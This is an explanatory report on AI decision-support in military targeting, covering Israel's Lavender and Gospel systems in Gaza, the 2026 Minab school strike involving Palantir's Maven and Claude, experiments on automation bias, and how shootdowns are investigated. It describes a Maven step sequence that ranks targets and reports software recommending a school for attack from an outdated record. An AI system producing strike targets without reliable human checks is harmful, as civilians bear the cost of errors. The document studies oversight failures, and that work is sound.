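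David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. This fits the example above, but working software also increased the effect of the rules. Without automation, the military could not have located thousands of junior militants at home so quickly, and a permissive rule about bombing their houses would have had less effect.

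In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) calls the campaign genocide and argues that political leaders supplied the intent and AI supplied the means. According to Ben Daniel, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded 5,000 targets in the first two days, and the chief of staff replied that the military did not have that many approved targets.

The argument is convincing about speed but less so about the death toll. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded about 15,000 deaths by the ceasefire of November 2023 and more than 72,000 by February 2026, so about four-fifths came after the weeks in which Lavender reportedly had its greatest influence. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the military was no longer mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. Artillery and ground fighting contributed to the later deaths, and the Gospel or other software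 may have as well, but there is no public count by cause.

### What others have confirmed

The tools are known to exist. The Israeli military names the Gospel and Lavender in its own article, and Human Rights Watch confirmed the function of "Where's Daddy?". But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how much other intelligence it combined with them.

The claim that the military loosened its limits on civilian deaths has the best independent support. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. An expert in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald also thought the military had accepted more civilian deaths than before. The military told the Post that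 its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", but it offered no figures that outsiders could check.

United Nations data are consistent with the reported attacks on homes. By 11 November 2023, 312 families had each lost ten or more members, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. The data cannot show which houses the software had recommended.

In September 2026, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Sight and Sound's *NAZA* reports that the film includes interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders. In *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), the directors call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act". Having 24 witnesses makes the film's evidence considerably stronger than that of the Lavender investigation, which had six. However, Abraham also wrote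 that investigation, so the film is not fully independent of it, and some of the witnesses may be the same people. Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA*.

Legal and academic studies have added more analysis than new facts. A June 2026 paper by Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argues that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. Rehak cites journalists' investigations for his description of the data Lavender uses. An overview by IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, also relies on investigative reporting to describe the tools. The figures of 37,000 names, 10 percent error and 20 seconds still come from Abraham's anonymous officers, and no public document confirms them.

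### Technology companies

There is much stronger evidence that American companies supplied the Israeli military than that they supplied these three systems. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the head of the military's computing center, said in a recorded talk on 10 July 2024 that the military used Amazon's cloud and AI tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data*. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes soldiers using a Google image tool to identify people in Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who opposed the company's work with the military, called this a misuse of software trained on family photographs. Neither report shows that Lavender or the Gospel ran on these companies' servers.

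In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Adelson (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* on the Israeli news site ynet, reported that in June 2026 the company announced tighter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new ways for employees to raise concerns. These changes resulted from an inquiry that Adelson describes as internal and the Israeli trade site People and Computers describes as external. Lavender reportedly uses this kind of phone data, but the claim that these recordings reached it is only an inference.

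## The strike on the Minab school in Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to choose targets. Accounts differ on how much it contributed to the mistake.

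### The attack and the death toll

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, gives the fullest account of the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When staff at the school heard the news, they phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. Some children were still waiting for their parents when the strike hit, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited in March.

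Satellite images show signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 meters long, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also counted seven. In passages quoted by the activist outlet YAC News in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission wrote that one missile hit the school's lower floor and a second hit the upper floor after children had gone upstairs. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school.

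| Source of the count | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108, probably an undercount | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of the dead |
| American press, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |

The Airwars minimum of 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, has the best support because its researchers identified all of them by name. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) credits the same figures to the UN mission, probably by mistake. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), republished from the UN's own news service, gives the mission's figures as more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.

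The evidence that the missile was American is very strong. A video shows a Tomahawk diving into the compound, and only the United States was firing Tomahawks in the war. President Donald Trump suggested in March that Iran might also have Tomahawks, but no official offered evidence of this. In late June he still said, "I don't think it was us." *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that by then Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

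### A school still listed as a base

The building once belonged to the neighboring IRGC base but became a school more than a decade before the attack. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, whose sources included officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

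A US official told the Associated Press that at least one American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as about 2019, seven years before the strike. But the information did not spread widely enough among the intelligence agencies and military staffs, and nobody added it to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the targets did not know that the building was a school.

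Planners could have learned from public sources that the site was a school, since it had a website and had been visible online for years. A person interviewed by The Intercept (2026) said that planners are supposed to corroborate a target with other intelligence and check for civilians as close to real time as possible. Rereading the same database entry would not have corroborated the target or shown whether civilians were there.

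The site's low priority may explain why the entry stayed wrong for so long. The compound included a naval base, and The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles. The navy became a priority for Trump only when the war began, so analysts may have had to prepare many neglected sites quickly.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to verify outdated intelligence again. Senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and the sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the software's safeguard against old data worked and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

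The UN mission gave another reason for the attack. It found that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. This is compatible with the outdated record, because a report of a commander would have seemed more credible if the building was already listed as an IRGC facility.

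### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, but by 2026 it covered most of the process of planning an attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and a Pentagon official he quotes, describe roughly these steps:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
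2. It produces lists of possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. For a chosen target, it suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon.
4. After the attack, it reviews reports of the damage and produces a new list.

Officers select targets and plans by clicking on a screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems". The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

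Maven also used Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Klare writes that the military merged the two in late 2024 and that the combined system could generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role for Claude: scanning and summarizing documents. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These descriptions could all be correct if Claude supplied information that other parts of Maven used to build the target lists. None of them connects Claude to the choice of the school.

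The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from its work because, according to Klare, the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace Anthropic.

### The dispute over AI's part

On 11 March, The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it and described the mistake as "human error in wartime". Central Command would not discuss AI while the inquiry continued.

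A week later, Albergotti argued on the news site Semafor that people were to blame, citing former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. The base was probably on a list of fixed targets the military had built up over decades, while AI mostly helped with unknown or moving ones. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

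Albergotti also wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. This is plausible for a program that compares images, since the new walls and entrance were visible. It is much less plausible for a program that ranks entries in a database, because it will rank a school as an IRGC facility if the database lists it as one.

Bloomberg's September account gave Maven a larger role. As EconoTimes summarizes it, people involved in the inquiry said that military records still labeled the site an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day of the war. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

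On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is very probably right, since Bloomberg also described a human decision and nobody has presented evidence that Maven could order a strike by itself.

These accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the process. People failed to correct the record, Maven recommended the site based on that record, staff did not check the recommendation properly, and a person approved the attack. The March reports conflict with Bloomberg's only if "human error" means that software had no part in the mistake. Bloomberg's sources could draw on a more advanced inquiry, but they were anonymous, and nobody has published the records that would show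 what Maven recommended.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Bad records can cause such mistakes on their own. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases did not show that the embassy had moved. But faster software can make old errors more dangerous. Let *N* be the number of targets, *q* the share that have become civilian without anyone updating the record, and *m* the share of those that reviewers miss. The number of civilian sites attacked by mistake is then

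$$N \times q \times m$$

Suppose *N* is 13,000 and *q* is an invented 1 percent, so 130 of the targets are really civilian. If reviewers miss a tenth of them, the military attacks 13 by mistake. If they miss half because they work faster or trust the list more, it attacks 65. Mistakes increase fivefold even though the software has added no false records.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had fewer specialists to catch such a mistake than a few years earlier. In late 2022 Congress directed it to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for reducing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply after taking charge. Wes Bryant, who had led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

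According to Bloomberg, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts did not cause the original error, because the record had been wrong for years, and Bryant said the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. But the cuts did remove people whose job was to find such errors. The specialists might have found this one, but only if they had looked beyond the military's own database, for example with a simple internet search.

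### The UN mission's legal finding

The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, originally to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters. In a report published on 17 September 2026, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

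Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, reports that the mission considered the Minab school the intended point of impact, not an accidental hit during an attack on the base. The mission argued that the United States was reckless, not that American officers knew the building was a school. It found that the building was clearly recognizable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. It wrote that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which it considered worse than negligence.

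The mission had good evidence about the building and the missiles, but less about what American officers knew. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. CNN's report of ignored warnings would help the mission's case, because officers who dismiss a warning about old data know there is some risk. But a general warning about many targets is weaker evidence of recklessness than a specific one about this building.

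The report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. In rejecting it, the White House and the State Department criticized the Human Rights Council but did not address the evidence about the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March, after the inquiry's preliminary conclusion, that even an unintended attack on the school violated the laws of war because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

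### The unpublished Pentagon report

On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and had finished much of their work by early July. Central Command was then reviewing the findings, and Hegseth said they would come out "when the appropriate time is right". CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

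Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report had not appeared by early December.

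## What experiments show about people who supervise automated systems

The excessive trust in Maven reported before the Minab strike is an example of automation bias. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later in simulated targeting. People in their experiments often accept a machine's wrong advice, but they also reject good advice and make many mistakes without a machine.

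### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A Patriot crew makes an error of commission when it fires at a jet that the computer has classified as a missile. Scenario fulfillment, the suspected mistake aboard the Vincennes, differs from automation bias because it can happen without a machine.

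In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described an experiment in which students made two kinds of error from automation bias. The students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and some also had a computer that announced important events. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. Students with the computer also followed its wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted them.

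Professional pilots made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, and the more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing signs that they expected a fault to produce. A false alarm may therefore cause something much like scenario fulfillment.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten or seven seconds to judge from wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

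Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Several things affected how often they did so after AI advice:

- **Knowledge of AI.** The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent for people with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.
- **Skill at the task.** People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, and people who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time.
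- **Stated confidence.** Describing the program as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised switching by about 2 percentage points.
- **Difficulty.** Harder rounds raised it by 3 or 4 points. These rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so the result does not isolate time pressure.

Some of the advice was correct, so switching measures reliance rather than error. A later study by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good switches from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

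Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. These rates include trials with correct advice, where nobody could make that mistake. In trials with wrong advice, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for skill at the task, knowledge of AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make too much distrust far more common than too much trust. This figure is probably much too high. Each cadet completed five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such trials is

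$$236 \times 5 \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, nearly all of them, although the study describes counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. That would leave almost no trials in which the advice and the first answer agreed. A cadet who was already right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would apparently be counted as having rejected the advice.

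Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser supposedly was. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are accurate. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and a manufacturer that overstated its system's testing could mislead the same cadets.

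### When following a machine is reasonable

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found a much stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, consider a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

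When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. They had been right in 72 percent of all trials before hearing from the robot, and after it disagreed they were right in 54 percent. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it. Participants were also more willing to change a target from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy.

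A reversal is not necessarily foolish, however. Let *a* be the person's accuracy and *b* the machine's, and suppose that their errors are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the chance that the person is right is

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+(1-a)b}$$

A person who is right 72 percent of the time should keep their answer when a guessing robot disagrees, because the answer still has a 72 percent chance of being right. If the robot is as accurate as the person, that chance is 50 percent, and if the robot is right 90 percent of the time, it is only 22 percent. The participants knew that the robot could make mistakes, but not how often. A supervisor in combat has the same problem if nobody has measured the system's accuracy under the current conditions.

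### People who reject or ignore advice

People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human forecasters to a better algorithm, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

The best evidence of this tendency in targeting comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) adds that the gap disappeared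 when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no automation bias.

This result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because people who approve fewer strikes on a machine's advice may still approve too many. It is also compatible with the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, where officers supposedly worked through long lists under pressure to find targets. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

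Some people give a machine's output little weight. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a patrol and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Labels on the screen, made to look like the output of image-recognition software, identified the scene correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels had no significant effect in a first round with 54 cadets. The researchers then blurred the clips to make the labels more useful, and again found no significant effect. This second round had only 27 cadets, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

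The same cadets made many mistakes that the labels cannot explain. They decided correctly in 78 percent of the clear clips and 69 percent of the blurred ones. Most errors came from a set of clips that included an unusually shaped camera. A fair test of a targeting aid therefore has to compare it with unaided human performance, as the 1999 flight experiment did, not with perfect performance.

Advice can also change people's minds whether it comes from a machine or a person. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command exercise. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After advice to minimize total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot adviser and 48 percent of those with a human adviser changed their answer. Almost all of them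 changed it again after the opposite advice. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

### Patriot and Aegis

Organizations can encourage or discourage reliance on a machine. CSET compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis because the two systems offer a similar range of modes, from manual to automatic.

CSET found that the Army and the Navy used the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and rote drills encouraged crews to trust it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the automatic functions are on. The Navy warned crews in a 1991 training manual that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

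CSET treats the manual as evidence of a bias toward human judgment. But under the manual, crews short of time also had to assume that an aircraft without a correct IFF reply was an enemy, and doubting the equipment did not make the crew any slower to fire.

The comparison also depends on a doubtful account of the Vincennes incident. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had no civilian identification to reject. But CSET writes that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, and Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion.

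CSET's comparison shows that two services can operate similar technology differently and that both can shoot down the wrong aircraft. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the Army's two shootdowns in 2003 and the Navy's in 1988 happened in different wars, against different threats, and nobody has counted how often crews on each system correctly held fire. A month after CSET published its study, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. This was another Navy failure, but much of the identification equipment was not working at the time.

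### What the usual remedies achieve

Some evidence suggests that training helps. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians, even after adjustment for skill and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, so Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none. If the same pattern occurs as individuals learn, a short course might increase their reliance on AI. In Mosier's cockpit study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often.

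None of these experiments tested a forced delay before approval. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot. They had nothing new to examine because the symbol was no longer visible. More time is likely to help only if the operator can use it to consult another source, as officers of the southern Patriot battery did in 2003 when they examined the flight data and held fire.

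There is a stronger case for giving operators independent data. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get people to question a recommendation and verify it for themselves. But access to the data is not enough. The students in the 1999 experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and often failed to use them. A display that makes operators record their own judgment before they see the computer's might help, but the aircraft experiments did not test this, because everyone answered first and there was no comparison group.

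Explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to the system's advice. This helps if the advice is good, but could do harm if a detailed explanation makes a bad target look convincing. Kahn and colleagues also warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A more accurate machine may make its supervisors less careful. A research review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still lead to fewer mistakes overall, even if its operators miss a larger share of its errors. In a hypothetical example, a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operators miss 30 percent of the errors, so 3 percent of its recommendations lead to mistakes. If a better system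 is wrong 1 percent of the time and its operators miss 80 percent of the errors, the share falls to 0.8 percent. The gain disappears if the military then uses the better system for many times as many attacks.

### How well the laboratory represents combat

Operators in combat could be better or worse at catching errors than the volunteers in these experiments. Wrong advice was common in the aircraft task, while a Patriot operator may watch a screen for days before seeing a serious error. Long periods without an error would probably make people less watchful. But a real operator may know how the equipment usually behaves and have colleagues to ask. Petrov's idea of what a real attack would look like helped him doubt the Soviet warning, and a volunteer in a short survey has little such knowledge.

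Most participants also worked alone, whereas on the Vincennes and in the Patriot units that shot down the F/A-18, mistakes spread among several people. Holbrook and colleagues say they tried only to make the decision feel grave, not to reproduce real military targeting. The Israeli study used a much more realistic display, but its participants knew that nobody would die.

Errors of omission are the largest gap in the military research. The aircraft task could not produce them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Experiments on single decisions also do not measure the effect of the volume of targets. Shereshevsky considers volume a more profound risk than automation bias, because software that finds lawful targets faster may lead to far more destruction even if people judge each one properly.

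Armed forces could run a better test during their own exercises. They could insert a few false tracks and outdated database entries into several days of routine work, hide some real threats from the software, and count how many of each the crews caught with and without the automated aid.

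## Who investigates, what is published and who pays

Real shootdowns are harder to investigate than experiments, in which researchers know which advice was wrong and keep every answer. After a shootdown, the armed force that fired usually holds the recordings, decides who may see them and often investigates itself. Families seeking compensation must also overcome secrecy rules and the legal immunity of states.

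### Kinds of inquiry

| Inquiry | Purpose | Access to software and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | To tell commanders what happened and whether to discipline anyone | The service's own recordings, by order |
| Safety investigation | To prevent a repeat | The same recordings, plus confidential statements from crews and manufacturers |
| Civil air-accident investigation | To prevent a repeat | Flight recorders, civilian radar and radio; military data only if the military cooperates |
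| Legislative audit | To check a government agency's work and spending | Most agency records, sometimes including program code |
| Criminal case | To decide whether a person is guilty | Whatever police can seize within reach of the court |
| UN inquiry | To establish facts and breaches of international law | Only what governments and witnesses choose to provide |

Military investigators have the best access because their service owns the weapon. Rear Admiral Fogarty, for example, could compare the Aegis tapes with the crew's testimony. But they have authority only over their own forces, so the British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado depended on American cooperation for any evidence from the Patriot battery. Legislative auditors can also get detailed technical access, as GAO did when it examined parts of Patriot's software after the Dhahran attack. Even investigators with full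 legal access will lack data if nobody made a recording, as at Dhahran, or if the recorders were broken, as in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18.

The American armed forces run safety investigations separately from command investigations. Safety investigators can promise crew members and manufacturers that their statements will be kept confidential and will not be used to punish them. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold such statements from Weber Aircraft, an ejection-seat maker that an injured pilot was suing. Witnesses probably disclose mistakes under this promise that they would hide from a disciplinary inquiry. The promise also keeps some of the frankest testimony about a weapon from the public.

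Civil investigations follow Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. According to ICAO, their sole purpose is prevention. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, so Iran led the investigation of Flight 752, which its own forces had shot down. In March 2026 ICAO's council amended the annex to deal with such conflicts of interest. The changes, which apply from 23 November 2028, allow but do not require a country to hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. They also make clear that investigators must get all evidence without delay. A civil agency may still struggle to enforce these rules against its own country's air defense command.

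A civil inquiry can establish a good deal without military data. According to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025), the preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 confirmed that Russian controllers closed the airspace eight minutes after the first impacts. That is strong evidence of poor coordination, but it does not show what the missile crew saw.

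### How evidence drops out of the record

Governments often keep the full report secret and publish a summary, which can mislead by leaving things out. The Navy's press summary on the Gettysburg did not mention the failing IFF. The Defense Science Board published only a few pages of its Patriot review, South Africa never released the Lohatla report, and the Pentagon has withheld its findings on the Minab school.

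Secrecy can also end a lawsuit. Under the American state secrets privilege, a court may have to exclude evidence if the head of the responsible department formally claims that it would reveal military secrets. The opinion in *Nejad v. United States* (1989), an early suit over Iran Air Flight 655 in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, traces the rule to a 1953 Supreme Court case about the crash of a B-29 bomber. The government had refused to give the accident report to the widows of three civilian engineers. The report, which became public decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment on board.

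The same privilege protected the makers of the Phalanx automatic gun. The family of a sailor killed on the USS Stark in 1987 sued the companies that made the ship's defenses, including Phalanx, which had not stopped the Iraqi missiles. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1991 because the family could not prove a design fault without secret information. Manufacturers also have their own reasons to withhold program code and test results, which are commercially valuable and can be used against them in court.

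Delay does further damage because witnesses forget and public interest fades. Iran took more than six months to send Flight 752's recorders to France for reading, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology kept by the victims' families. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that security cases make up a disproportionate share of accident investigations that never produce a full public report.

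Lawsuits sometimes reveal facts that an official report left out. The Pentagon had redacted the finding that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. The government's lawyers later acknowledged the ship's location there in briefs to the International Court of Justice, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

### Which incidents become public

All of these filters are weaker when the dead are airline passengers or allied troops. Wreckage lands in public view, relatives organize, and a foreign government demands answers. When a crew tracks a friendly jet but holds fire, the only record may be a log entry. If software mistakes a decoy for a tank, the attacker may never find out, or may not want the enemy to know. Deaths of civilians in a country with a weak government fall between these extremes. The Pentagon reviewed the attack on the van at Barisha again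 only after journalists investigated.

Suppose that automated systems contribute to 105 errors. Five kill airline passengers or allied troops, and all five become public. The other 100 are near misses or mistakes against enemy targets, and 4 percent of those become public. The public then knows of

$$5 + (100 \times 0.04) = 9 \text{ errors}$$

In this invented example, more than half of the known errors killed passengers or allies, although fewer than one in 20 of all errors did. Real records probably also overrepresent these fatal errors.

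As with Patriot in 2003, calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times a system could have failed. Armed forces rarely publish that figure, so a list of known incidents gives a minimum number of errors but not a failure rate.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy did not discipline Captain Will Rogers, and he later received the Legion of Merit for his service commanding the Vincennes. The United States offered money to the victims' families but still maintained that it had acted lawfully in self-defense.

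Two groups of families sued in American courts. In *Nejad*, relatives of four passengers brought claims against the government and 12 defense contractors. They argued that the Navy had been negligent in carrying out the president's decision to send warships to the Gulf, and said they were not questioning the decision itself. The judge replied that the Constitution leaves both the decision and its execution to the president and the armed forces, and that courts have no standards for judging reasonable care in combat.

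In *Koohi*, the appeals court disagreed with part of this reasoning. It held that courts can hear claims for damages over military operations, even from enemy civilians, but it dismissed the case for two other reasons:

- **The government.** Americans and foreigners can sue the United States only where Congress has allowed it. Congress had made an exception for combat "during time of war". The court applied this to the undeclared fighting in the Gulf, reasoning that Congress did not want soldiers to worry about lawsuits in battle.
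- **The manufacturers.** The families said that defects in Aegis had contributed to the mistake. The court held that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people against whom American forces directed fire in authorized combat.

The first reason applies better to a captain with minutes to decide than to an engineer who designed a display years earlier. The court dealt with that difficulty by holding that the engineer's company owed the passengers no duty. As a result, no judge examined whether Aegis was defectively designed, although Fogarty had recommended changes to its displays. *Koohi* was decided by a regional appeals court, not the Supreme Court.

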